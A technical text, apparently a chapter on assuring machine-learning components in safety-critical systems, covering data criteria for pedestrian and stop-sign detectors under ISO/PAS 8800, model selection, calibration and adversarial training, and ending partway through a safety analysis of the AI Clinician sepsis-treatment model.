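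An evenly divided test set is still useful if the developers measure each condition separately and then weight the results by how often the conditions occur. A representative sample of 10,000 encounters contains about 100 of the rare kind, so its estimate of the 10% failure rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points. An evenly divided set of the same size contains 5,000, which reduces the error to 0.4 points. But the weighted result also depends on the weights, since the failure rate in operation doubles to 0.4% if the rare condition occurs in 3% of encounters instead of 1%.

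AMLAS also calls for a third kind of data, used for final verification. Hawkins and colleagues want the team that collects these data to test the model "to breaking point" by looking for difficult but realistic situations, so the data do not represent ordinary traffic. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) describes a test set for pedestrian detection that also favours difficult scenes, with many crowds and many small or half-hidden people. It cautions against treating the result for each group of images as an independent estimate of robustness, because one image can belong to several groups and the set still contains too few images with darkness or glare.

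### From a failure to a new criterion

The first version of the data criteria is rarely complete, so developers use test failures to refine them. For example, Gauerhof and colleagues suggest comparing how well the detector finds people in groups and people on their own, and adding more images of groups if it does worse on groups.

The first step is to group the failures. Suppose a detector misses 79 pedestrians in a test on 10,000 images, each showing one pedestrian. In clear weather it misses 40 of 8,000, in rain without an umbrella 9 of 1,800, and in rain with an umbrella 30 of 200. Most of the misses occur in clear weather, but the miss rate there is 0.5%, compared with 15% for people under umbrellas.

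The second step is to find the condition that the failures share. Rain alone cannot be the cause, because the detector misses only 0.5% of people in rain without umbrellas. The cause may be the umbrella, or the umbrella together with rain. A few pictures of people with umbrellas on dry days would help to decide. Groups of images are easiest to act on if they follow the dimensions of the ODD. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies this approach to images of pedestrians and finds it more useful than a method that automatically generates text descriptions of groups.

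The developers can then write the new criterion, which must be more specific than "more umbrellas". It might require 3,000 images of at least 300 different people under umbrellas, at distances of 10 to 60 metres, with a third of the images from dry days. It should also require images of umbrellas with nobody under them, such as parasols outside a café, because otherwise the network may learn that every umbrella is a pedestrian.

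After collecting the images, the developers retrain the network and test it on new pictures of people with umbrellas. Testing it only on the 30 images that revealed the problem is not enough, because a network can learn to handle those images without getting better at detecting people with umbrellas in general. For this reason, Hawkins and colleagues insist that developers must not see the verification data. The developers must also repeat the tests for the other conditions, because retraining changes the whole network and may make it perform worse in them.

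Sometimes the necessary images already exist but have too little influence on training. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a detector had trouble with bicycles partly hidden by a person. Giving such images more weight during further training improved its scores for bicycles more than further training on all bicycle images did. Developers can also generate artificial images, for example of rain, fog or glare, but must then show that these resemble real ones.

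### Experiments with targeted data

Two recent experiments measured failures before and after developers added data for the conditions in which a model had failed. Both also tested whether targeted data worked better than the same amount of other data.

In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) studied a robot that navigates a simulated office by camera. One AI model examined the images from each collision and suggested a cause, and a second model sorted the causes into groups, such as thin protruding objects and featureless walls. The researchers then collected 40,000 additional training samples in places that matched these groups. The share of runs that failed fell from 46% to 18%, compared with 34% when the same number of samples was collected evenly. The researchers warn that the AI models can give plausible but wrong explanations,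 and they do not say whether the final test took place in parts of the office that were missing from the new data.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied pedestrians who step out from behind a vehicle. Their models don't draw boxes but plan the car's path from camera images. The researchers built three-dimensional copies of recorded street scenes and inserted a vehicle and a pedestrian. They divided the scenes into four levels of difficulty according to how soon the car would hit the pedestrian after the person came into view, from 1.1 to 2 seconds. After each round of training they measured the failure rate m at each level b, and used it to set that level's share q of the next round's scenes:

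q(b) = m(b) ÷ (sum of m over all four levels)

If the failure rates were 60%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the four levels would receive about 200, 100, 67 and 33 of the next 400 scenes. Each level receives a small minimum number of scenes so that none drops out. The final test used 200 scenes from other recordings, which were not used in these decisions.

For one model, ReCogDrive, the rate of predicted collisions in the final test fell from 61% to 23.5% over five rounds. The first round, which divided the scenes evenly among the levels, reduced the rate to 33.3%, so most of the improvement came from having any examples of hidden pedestrians. Two more rounds that targeted the hardest scenes lowered it to 24.9%, six percentage points below the 30.9% reached by the same amount of training with evenly divided scenes. These are not failure rates for real traffic, because the test contains equal numbers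 of scenes at each level.

Luo and colleagues also show that a model can score better on collisions and still be worse overall. Each training scene had a twin with the same parked vehicle but no pedestrian, so that the model could learn when not to brake. When the researchers left out the twins, predicted collisions fell to 5.6%, but the model braked almost regardless of whether a pedestrian was there. In scenes without a pedestrian, its score for forward progress dropped from 0.67 to 0.22. The twins serve the same purpose as the empty parasols in the umbrella example.

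The plans of a second model, AutoVLA, improved in tests at fixed moments along a given route. But when the model drove through the simulation itself, so that each decision affected what it saw next, it hit the pedestrian in 75% of drives, up from 36%. Further training in which the model drove itself reduced this to 12%. Developers therefore have to retest the component in the way the car will use it.

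Finally, the researchers ran ReCogDrive in a real car on a test track with a pedestrian dummy. The original model passed the dummy safely in one of five trials, and the retrained one in four of five. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about one time in five. A version with additional training in the simulator passed the dummy safely in two trials.

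In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025), a hair-colour classifier had trouble with blond men. Adding pictures of blond men helped more than adding the same number of random pictures, especially for the group with the worst results. The closest evidence for detectors is weaker, because the added training used images from the existing training data. In that study, *VISLIX* (2025), three experts identified eight groups of images in which a person detector did badly. Further training on similar images raised its mean average precision, a score that reflects both missed and false detections, from 0.754 to as much as 0.788. Both experiments support the method, but neither collected new photographs for a pedestrian detector, so they don't show how much it would help at a real crossing.

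### What practitioners find difficult

Developers in industry often struggle to write data criteria at all. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people with experience of ML in critical systems, most of them from the car and telecommunications industries. Six said that their requirements did not specify how varied the data should be or when a dataset was complete. One described a requirement to collect data in varying weather and asked what that meant. Another asked, "How much in rainy conditions, and how much should be in snowy situations?"

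Gauerhof and colleagues' requirements leave the same question open, because RQ9 to RQ13 all require a "sufficient" range of something without giving a number. One interviewee also mentioned a requirement that images must contain a road, but it didn't specify what kind of road, and neither does RQ4.

Four interviewees reported a lack of guidelines for selecting data. Heyn and colleagues found that teams often rely instead on "grown habits" that nobody has properly documented. Three interviewees had difficulty because the operating domain was unclear, and some teams defined the domain by the data they happened to have. In the crossing study, by contrast, the ODD determines what data the developers need.

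Five interviewees said that the standards their companies used did not provide suitable guidance for ML. One pointed out that ISO 26262 sets acceptable hourly fault rates for hardware but not for software. Sahu and Carlan similarly complain that ISO 21448 requires datasets to approximate the real world but does not explain how to collect them. In their survey of the field, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) also suggest that traditional ways of writing safety requirements may not work well for ML.

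Ten interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, and the companies' contacts proposed the interview candidates. Heyn and colleagues recommend that companies replace habits with a systematic process that connects each data requirement to a system requirement. They expect this could also reduce the amount of data a team needs.

Developers using such a process still have to find the missing numbers. They can determine some of them by experiment, adding data for a condition until the failure rate on new test data reaches its target. This works only as long as more data helps. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, ReCogDrive improved little after the third round, with predicted collisions still above 23%. It also remained poor throughout at braking harder once the pedestrian appeared, although every round included examples of a driver doing so.

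## A traffic-sign detector: tuning and selecting the model

When more data no longer reduces the failure rate, developers can change how they train the model, or train many versions and choose among them. Both belong to Burton's fourth group of design-time measures. The British Standards Institution (BSI) has published an example, based on the specification ISO/PAS 8800, that applies these steps to an imaginary stop-sign detector.

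### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI systems in series-production vehicles. It also covers some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. PAS stands for Publicly Available Specification, a document that ISO can issue faster and with less consensus than an International Standard.

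Under the specification, developers must justify that the technique they choose can meet the safety requirements. They must also define changes to the architecture, the development process or both that are sufficient to meet these requirements and reduce the risk from remaining errors, and argue that the changes work. They must analyse how weaknesses in a dataset could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and trace each data requirement to a safety requirement. If the model meets its requirements for only some inputs, they must report this to the engineers responsible for the vehicle, who can then restrict where it operates.

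ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a performance level that models must reach. ISO explains that the uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed process or product requirements. Annexes describe possible measures and common performance metrics, but each project has to choose its own and defend the choice. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe the same difficulty in a Siemens project on obstacle detection for driverless regional trains. They found that experts often have to set the thresholds by judgement, because it may be unclear how much a particular model weakness affects the train's safety.

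ISO marked the specification "to be revised" in February 2026 and abandoned a plan to replace it with a two-part specification. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 covers definitions and Part 2 covers general requirements. Later parts may add detail for particular methods, such as machine learning. In June 2026 ISO also began work on a technical report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. For now, developers have a framework for arguing that a metric is suitable but no agreed list of suitable metrics.

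### Three safety requirements for stop signs

The BSI example, in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), closely follows the one that Paterson and colleagues use to explain AMLAS. A camera films the road, and pre-processing adjusts the light levels, removes noise and resizes the image. Pre-processing may also reject an image that is too dark or too noisy, and the car can then switch to a safe state. A neural network then draws a box around each traffic sign and names its type. A separate decision component combines the results from many frames with information from other sensors.

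The network has three safety requirements:

- *Missed signs (SR1):* it must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- *False detections (SR2):* where there is no stop sign, it must report one in fewer than 1% of frames.
- *Position (SR3):* it must locate each stop sign to within 1.2 metres.

The wording of SR2 comes from Paterson and colleagues. Hawkins's version is ambiguous because it forbids detecting an absent sign "with a probability > 99% per frame", which, taken literally, would allow false detections in almost every frame.

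The limits should follow from how many missed stop signs people would tolerate per 1,000 miles, how many signs the car passes in that distance, and how many detections the decision component needs. Pai's derivation for the aircraft brake follows the same steps. But Hawkins gives none of these values, so a reader cannot check whether 95% is strict enough.

The effect of the false detections that the limit allows depends heavily on the decision component. At 30 frames per second, a false detection in 1% of frames means one about every three seconds. If the decision component waited for three detections in a row, and false detections were independent from frame to frame, it would wrongly confirm a sign about once every nine hours. However, an advertising board that looks like a stop sign could fool the network in every frame, and waiting for three detections would not prevent a wrong confirmation.

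### Mean average precision

Hawkins combines the three requirements into a single requirement that the trained model reach a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. This metric, the usual score for object detectors, is calculated from three simpler quantities.

The first is intersection over union, which SMIRK's tests also used. It is the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A detection counts as correct if this ratio reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5. *Precision* is the share of the reported signs that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real signs that the detector finds.

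Each detection also has a confidence value. If the developers accept only very confident detections, precision is usually high and recall low. As they lower the threshold, the detector finds more signs but usually makes more false detections too. Average precision summarises the results over all thresholds. Going through the detections from the most to the least confident, it adds up

AP = Σ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) · Pₖ

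where Rₖ and Pₖ are the recall and precision after the first k detections. The result is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and a perfect detector scores 1. The mean average precision is the mean of this value over all classes of object. Some versions also average over several limits for the overlap.

Two very different detectors can have the same score. Suppose a test set contains 900 images with one stop sign each and many with no stop sign.

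| Detector | Signs found | False detections | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 810 of 900 | 0 | 0.90 |
| B | 900 of 900 | 100, spread evenly over all confidence levels | about 0.90 |

Detector A keeps a precision of 1 up to a recall of 0.9, but never finds the remaining signs. Detector B finds every sign, but one in ten of its detections is false at any threshold. A car with detector A may drive through a junction without stopping, while a car with detector B may brake for no reason and be hit from behind. These dangers differ in severity and in what the rest of the car can do about them, but average precision does not distinguish between them.

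Detector A also meets the requirement for the model but violates SR1, the safety requirement behind it, because it misses 10% of signs and SR1 allows 5%. Average precision cannot exceed the detector's highest recall, so a score of 0.90 guarantees only that the detector could find at least 90% of signs at its lowest threshold. Even a score of 0.95 would not guarantee that the detector meets SR1 if the car used a higher threshold. Whether detector B meets SR2 depends on the number of images without a sign, since a hundred false detections are 10% of 1,000 such images but 0.1% of 100,000.

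The link to SR3 is even weaker. Suppose the car estimated a sign's distance from the size of its box. A box with the right centre but 1.4 times the true width and height still has an overlap of about 0.5, yet it would lead the car to place a sign 80 metres away at 57 metres, an error of 23 metres. To estimate that distance to within 1.2 metres, the car would need a box whose height was accurate to 1.5%. If the camera's image is 1,280 pixels wide and its field of view is 50 degrees, a sign 75 centimetres high is only about 13 pixels high at 80 metres, so the box's height could be wrong by no more than a fifth of a pixel. The car would need a map or another sensor to meet SR3 at long range.

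Hawkins acknowledges that developers have to justify the threshold of 0.90 against all three safety requirements. For SR3, he proposes showing that any overlap too poor for the mAP requirement also violates the distance limit. But developers need to show the reverse, that any detection more than 1.2 metres off also counts as wrong in the mAP calculation. Otherwise a model could meet its mAP requirement with boxes that violate the distance limit.

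### Ranking detectors by the errors that matter

Burton's warning that benchmark scores have limited use for safety decisions also applies to scores that count only missed pedestrians. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues trained 44 detectors, eleven with each of four feature networks. They first ranked the detectors by the standard benchmark, an averaged miss rate for pedestrians at least 50 pixels high and mostly visible.

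They then calculated a rate for the pedestrians most at risk. They estimated that an automatic emergency brake needs 22 metres for a car at 30 km/h, including a safety distance, and counted clearly visible people within that range as the foreground. They counted only ghost detections as false, because a slightly misplaced box around a real person disturbs the car less than a box around nothing. The table gives the mean over the eleven detectors with each network.

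| Feature network | Standard miss rate | Foreground miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| HRNet | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| MDLA | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| CSP | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| FPN | 11.6% | 1.9% |

HRNet comes first in both columns, but the order of the other three networks is reversed. MDLA is second on the standard benchmark and last in the foreground. The main reason is that the dataset contains 1,269 clearly visible pedestrians in the background and only 348 in the foreground, so the standard score depends mostly on distant people. The difference between HRNet and FPN in the foreground is small enough to be chance variation between training runs.

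Averaging over thresholds also hides how detectors differ at the single threshold a car would use. For each detector, Feifel and colleagues looked for the highest threshold at which it missed the fewest people in the foreground. This was 0.08 for one HRNet detector and 0.24 for one FPN detector, and it varied greatly even between detectors with the same network. Seven of the 44 detectors missed someone in the foreground even at a threshold of 0.01. Neither averaged score predicted how many ghost detections a detector would make at its own best threshold. An FPN detector made the fewest, about one in every two images, but a team that chose by the benchmark alone would probably have discarded it.

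For stop signs, developers could similarly report misses within 80 metres and false detections on the planned path, both at the threshold the car will use. Mean average precision would still help them compare versions during development but would not replace these two figures as evidence for SR1 and SR2.

### Misses in successive frames

As with the aircraft brake, a miss rate per frame does not show whether misses occur together. SR1 allows the detector to miss a sign in 5% of frames. If misses are independent, the chance of missing it in five particular frames in a row is

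0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about one in three million. If the detector misses the sign either in all five frames or in none, the chance is 0.05, or one in twenty. The second figure is 160,000 times the first, although both detectors miss 5% of frames.

Real detectors are likely to fall between these cases. In the middle row below, 4% of signs are hard to see, perhaps because branches partly cover them.

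| Pattern of misses | Missed frames | Chance of five misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 0.0000003 |
| 80% of frames missed for hard signs, 1.9% for the rest | 5% | 0.013 |
| All frames of a sign missed, or none | 5% | 0.05 |

A few hard signs are enough to bring the result close to the worst case. Improving the detector on easy signs would lower the overall miss rate but would hardly change the chance of a long run of misses.

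Whether five misses in a row matter depends on the car's speed and braking. At 50 km/h, the car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or about 170 frames at 30 frames per second. If it brakes comfortably at 3 metres per second squared, it stops in about 32 metres, which leaves some 100 frames to confirm the sign before braking. Five misses then delay the confirmation by a sixth of a second and do little harm. Missing a sign on the entire approach is dangerous, and SR1 would allow this for one sign in twenty if the detector found the others in every frame.

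Developers therefore need another limit, either on the number of consecutive misses or on the share of approaches in which the car confirms the sign too late. SMIRK and the crossing study both limit misses within groups of five frames, and Pai limits the chance of missing a whole sign. To test a detector against such a limit, the team needs video of complete approaches, because separate images don't show which misses are consecutive.

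### Synthetic rain and a reused network

The 0.90 requirement also has to hold at four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and at three levels each of ambient light, concealment and damage to the sign. Hawkins describes a dataset of about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. The team removes signs that do not occur in the UK and checks the data for relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness.

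Completeness requires the data to cover every viable combination of conditions. Six conditions with these levels give 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across the 43 classes, which is more than the number of images. Some combinations are impossible in practice, but many of the others can have at most a few examples.

In the completeness check, the team finds too few images with heavy rain. It adds synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and a generative AI model for rain and glare. People then inspect a random sample to confirm that the images are relevant and accurate.

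A synthetic image can look convincing to a person and still differ from a photograph in ways that affect a network. Zeller and Schnitzer report that their train project could not show that it had closed the gap between synthetic and real data, and they know of no publication that has done so. A team could at least compare the detector's miss rates on the few real photographs of heavy rain and on synthetic images of similar scenes. If the rates differ clearly, the synthetic images are weak evidence for SR1, although they may still help in training.

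Hawkins chooses YOLO, the same type of detector as in SMIRK. The team starts with a network from the perception system of an autonomous truck and continues training it on traffic signs, a method called transfer learning. The first layers of such a network already respond to edges, colours and simple shapes, so training needs less computing time and often less data.

Hawkins justifies the choice by YOLO's earlier use in automated driving and the similarity of the two driving tasks. These are reasonable grounds for trying the network, but they do not show that it can meet the new requirements. The truck's training data may also have lacked the same conditions, such as heavy rain, or its camera may have viewed signs from higher up. The retrained network can keep weaknesses from that data, so the team has to look for them in its own tests.

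The team makes two changes to the training. The first, mix-up, blends pairs of training images. In its basic form for image classification, it creates a new image and a new label from two existing ones:

x = a · x₁ + (1 − a) · x₂ and y = a · y₁ + (1 − a) · y₂

If a = 0.7, the image is 70% stop sign and 30% speed-limit sign, and the correct output is 0.7 for the first class and 0.3 for the second. Training on such mixtures discourages the network from changing its output abruptly between similar images. Versions for object detection blend the images in the same way but keep the bounding boxes from both.

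The second change is a learning rate scheduler. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the network's parameters. A scheduler typically starts with large steps, to make quick progress, and ends with small ones, so that the parameters settle near a good solution instead of jumping around it.

Hawkins asks the team to record the reason for each change and the improvement it brought. Paterson and colleagues add that a new combination of techniques needs its own evidence, because one technique may reduce the benefit of another. Neither source reports measured improvements for this example, so the example shows what a development log should contain but not how much either change helps with stop signs.

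### Choosing from the Pareto front

Training starts from partly random settings and uses images in random order, so every run produces a slightly different network. The team trains many candidates, tests them on internal test data, and then has to choose one from those that meet the requirements for performance and robustness.

A candidate is *Pareto optimal* if no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Pareto-optimal candidates form the Pareto front. Hawkins describes plotting the candidates' mAP, but a single score gives only a ranking. Paterson and colleagues give a clearer version, which plots missed signs against false detections. The following candidates are invented, and all meet SR1 and SR2.

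| Candidate | Frames with a sign in which it misses the sign | Frames without a sign in which it reports one |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| B | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| C | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| D | 4.5% | 0.1% |

The team can rule out candidate C because B is better on both measures. A, B and D form the Pareto front, and to choose among them the team has to decide how many false detections are as bad as one miss.

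Suppose a stop sign is in range in 1% of frames. Out of 10,000 frames, A misses the sign in 2 and makes about 89 false detections, B misses it in 3 and makes about 40, and D misses it in 4.5 and makes about 10. If a miss is as bad as 10 false detections, D is the best choice. If it is as bad as 30, B is best, and if it is as bad as 100, A is best. The choice also depends on how common stop signs are, so the best model may differ between a city and a motorway.

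The ratio comes from the safety analysis of the vehicle, not from the training results, so Hawkins asks the team to consider what the car does after a missed frame and after a false detection, and to record its reasons. These error rates are estimates, and the best of many candidates usually does well partly by luck, so the final verification needs separate data.

Developers often automate the choice with a fitness function, a formula that combines several measures into one number. By default, YOLOv5, the version of YOLO in SMIRK, gives a weight of 0.1 to mean average precision at an overlap of 0.5 and 0.9 to the average over overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95. Recall and precision at a particular threshold have no weight of their own. The software may therefore rank a network that draws very exact boxes above one that misses fewer pedestrians, even though SMIRK can tolerate a position error of 50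 centimetres and gains little from very exact boxes. A team can change the weights, but in any weighted sum a large improvement on one measure can still make up for a decline on another. It is safer to first reject every candidate that violates a safety limit and then use the fitness function to rank the rest.

### Holding 0.90 in haze

People not involved in the model's development assemble the data for the final verification. They include more images from the extremes of each condition and from difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Fog is a particular concern because of the camera on the target vehicle, and Hawkins wants the detector to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver.

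To find the limit, the team adds artificial haze and increases it until the model no longer meets the requirement. In a simple model of haze, each pixel x becomes a mixture of its own colour and a uniform fog colour c:

x′ = (1 − ε) · x + ε · c

The image is unchanged at a haze level ε of 0 and shows only fog at 1. The chosen model keeps a mean average precision of at least 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

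Paterson and colleagues use DeepCert, a tool that combines tests with formal verification. The verification is a mathematical proof that covers every haze level up to a limit, not just the levels tested. The proof applies only to the images in the verification set, not to all stop signs. DeepCert was designed for networks that classify images, so the researchers propose a different method for checking the boxes. They call the plot of the haze results illustrative and say it supports the safety argument only if the car does not normally encounter haze above 0.5.

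A rough calculation suggests that it would. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If visibility V is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, a sign at distance d has a haze level of about

ε = 1 − 0.05^(d/V)

For a sign 80 metres away, the level reaches 0.5 when visibility is about 350 metres, which is fairly light fog. When visibility is 100 metres, the level at 80 metres is 0.91, and it falls below 0.5 only when the car is within 23 metres of the sign. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 32 metres to brake comfortably, so to stop within 23 metres it would have to brake harder or already be driving more slowly.

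This conversion ignores blur and differences in how large the signs appear, so it does not prove that the detector would fail. But it shows why a level of 0.5 means little until the team relates it to real fog. Hawkins's comparison with human drivers is also untested, because the example does not measure how well people see the same signs. If the detector is too weak, the team can improve it or, as Hawkins suggests, allow the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog.

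### Temperature scaling

Some tuning measures leave the network's parameters unchanged. Temperature scaling, Burton's remedy for unreliable confidence values, is one of them. It divides the raw score, or logit, zᵢ of each class i by a constant T before softmax turns the scores into confidence values:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

The sum runs over all classes j, and T is the temperature. An ordinary classifier uses T = 1. Higher temperatures move the confidence values closer together.

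Suppose the logits for an image are 3 for a stop sign, 1 for a speed limit and 0 for a warning sign.

| Temperature | Stop sign | Speed limit | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| T = 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

Changing T alters the confidence but keeps the classes in the same order. The developers choose the T that minimises the average of −log p over their held-out images, where p is the confidence in the correct class. This measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. If images with these logits showed a stop sign 63% of the time, a speed limit 23% and a warning sign 14%, T = 2 would be the best choice.

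The method is simple and often effective. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) applied it to a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes, and reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 16.5% to 1.3%.

But the developers choose a single T for all images. If 95% of their held-out images show clear weather, T will suit clear weather, and the network may still be overconfident in fog. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by gradually distorting the test images. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but as the distortion grew, it did clearly worse than methods such as averaging the outputs of several networks. Confidence values are therefore likely to be least reliable in the conditions where the rest of the car most needs them. The train project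 did not solve this problem either, and Zeller and Schnitzer list uncertainty among the concerns for which they had no demonstrated solution.

Changing T also affects any later step that uses a fixed threshold. For example, a decision component that accepts only signs with a confidence of at least 0.7 accepts the sign in the table at T = 1 but rejects it at T = 2. Developers have to reset such thresholds and measure the miss rate again.

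Mean average precision may not reveal overconfidence. If a detector calculates one logit for "stop sign" in each box, dividing all the logits by the same temperature T does not change the order of the detections. Average precision depends only on that order, so a badly overconfident detector and its corrected version have the same score.

### Adversarial training

Unlike temperature scaling, adversarial training changes the network itself, to make it less sensitive to small changes in its input. Ordinary training looks for parameters w that minimise the average loss L over the training images. Adversarial training minimises the loss after the most harmful change δ within a permitted size ε:

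minimise over w: the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with every pixel of δ between −ε and ε

Here f is the network with parameters w, x is an image and y is its correct label. For each batch of images, the training software calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss. It usually repeats this several times, keeping the total change within ε. It then updates the parameters using the altered images and their original labels. With seven steps, each update takes about eight times as much computing as in ordinary training.

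A model with three features is enough to show the effect. Suppose it reports a stop sign when the score

2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃

is positive, and an image scores 0.3. If every feature may change by 0.1, the worst change lowers the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35, to −0.05, and the model misses the sign. Training on the altered features adjusts the weights until the score stays positive.

Saralajew and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits showed that the protection covers mainly the kind of change used in training. Researchers often limit the change to each pixel to about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but fog with a haze level of 0.5 can change a black pixel by 0.5. To prepare a stop-sign detector for fog, developers would have to train it on foggy images or search for the most harmful haze level in each training step.

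Making a network robust to small changes can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose a network can classify signs correctly 90% of the time from their outline, and 99% of the time from a hundred faint details of texture and colour combined. If the permitted change is larger than these details, it can reverse all of them at once. A robust network therefore has to rely on the outline, and its accuracy on ordinary images falls towards 90%.

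Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) measured such a loss in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They trained the same type of network in three ways to sort small photographs into ten classes, and tested each version against a strong attack that takes many small steps.

| Training | Correct on original images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
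| On changes made in one step | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| On changes made in several steps | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The last network was by far the most robust, but it made more than twice as many mistakes on original images as the ordinary one. The network trained on one-step changes lost accuracy and gained no protection, so developers need to test with stronger attacks than those they trained on. The conflict between robustness and accuracy is more severe for some tasks than for others. On the much easier images of digits, the network that Saralajew and colleagues trained on disturbed images lost almost no accuracy on the originals.

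These attacks are worst cases calculated using knowledge of the network. Random sensor noise is unlikely to produce them, and ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks from its scope. For a detector whose main problem is fog, better results under attack would therefore be a weak reason to accept a large loss of accuracy in clear weather.

When robustness to a realistic condition does conflict with accuracy elsewhere, an average can favour the wrong model. Suppose an ordinary detector misses a stop sign in 2% of frames in clear weather and 12% in fog, while a version trained on foggy images misses it in 3.5% and 4.8%. If 5% of driving takes place in fog, the ordinary detector misses 2.5% of frames overall and the fog-trained detector about 3.6%. However, the ordinary detector exceeds the 5% limit in fog, while the fog-trained detector meets it in both conditions. A team that applies SR1 separately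 to each condition would choose the fog-trained detector. A team that excludes fog from the operating domain could choose the ordinary one, provided the car reliably detects when fog begins.

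## The AI Clinician for sepsis: changing what the model is trained to pursue

Sepsis is an infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure, and it often lowers blood pressure. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little of either can starve the organs of blood and too much can damage them, but nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient. A model that recommends doses therefore cannot learn from examples with a known right answer, such as a box around a pedestrian, as the detectors and classifiers in the earlier cases did.

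The AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They had no correct doses for it to copy, so they trained it to pursue the patient's survival. This gives developers another design-time measure, because they can change the model's behaviour by changing its reward.

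### Learning doses from hospital records

The AI Clinician uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the highest total reward. A *reward* is a number that the developers attach to an event, and a *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation. Because trying out drug doses on patients would be dangerous, the AI Clinician learned from what doctors had done and what happened to their patients.

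The records came from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. The developers divided each record into four-hour steps and described the patient at each step by 48 variables, including age, blood pressure and laboratory results. An algorithm sorted these descriptions into 750 groups of similar cases, called states. Each action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. Each record ended with a reward of +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

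The program estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which is the total reward to expect after that action. One common method, Q-learning, goes through the records and corrects the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward received during the step, s′ is the patient's next state, and the maximum is the value of the best action there. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ makes later rewards count slightly less. If the current estimate is 40, the best next value is 60, r is 0, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the estimate rises to 40 + 0.1 × (59.4 − 40) = 41.9. After many such corrections, the policy chooses the action with the highest value in each state.

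The developers also limited the available actions by leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the records. In a reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) present this as a safety measure. They report that doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, the system recommends an action that doctors chose at most 5% of the time. A limit based on frequency also cannot exclude a dangerous decision that doctors make often.

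### Four hazards in the records

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, followed the principles of AMLAS to look for such decisions. They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment. The table gives the number of data points at which patients were in the stated condition and how often their doctors then made the unsafe decision.

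| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Data points | Unsafe decisions by doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| B | Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Blood pressure at most 55, venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.9%) |
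| D | Blood pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | Highest fluid dose, over 240 mL per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

Blood pressure here is the mean arterial pressure, and venous pressure, measured near the heart, is a rough sign of how full the circulation is. Both are in millimetres of mercury. The whole dataset has 984,269 data points. The original records averaged 14.4 four-hour steps, or about 246,000 in total. That is about a quarter as many, so the data points are probably hourly.

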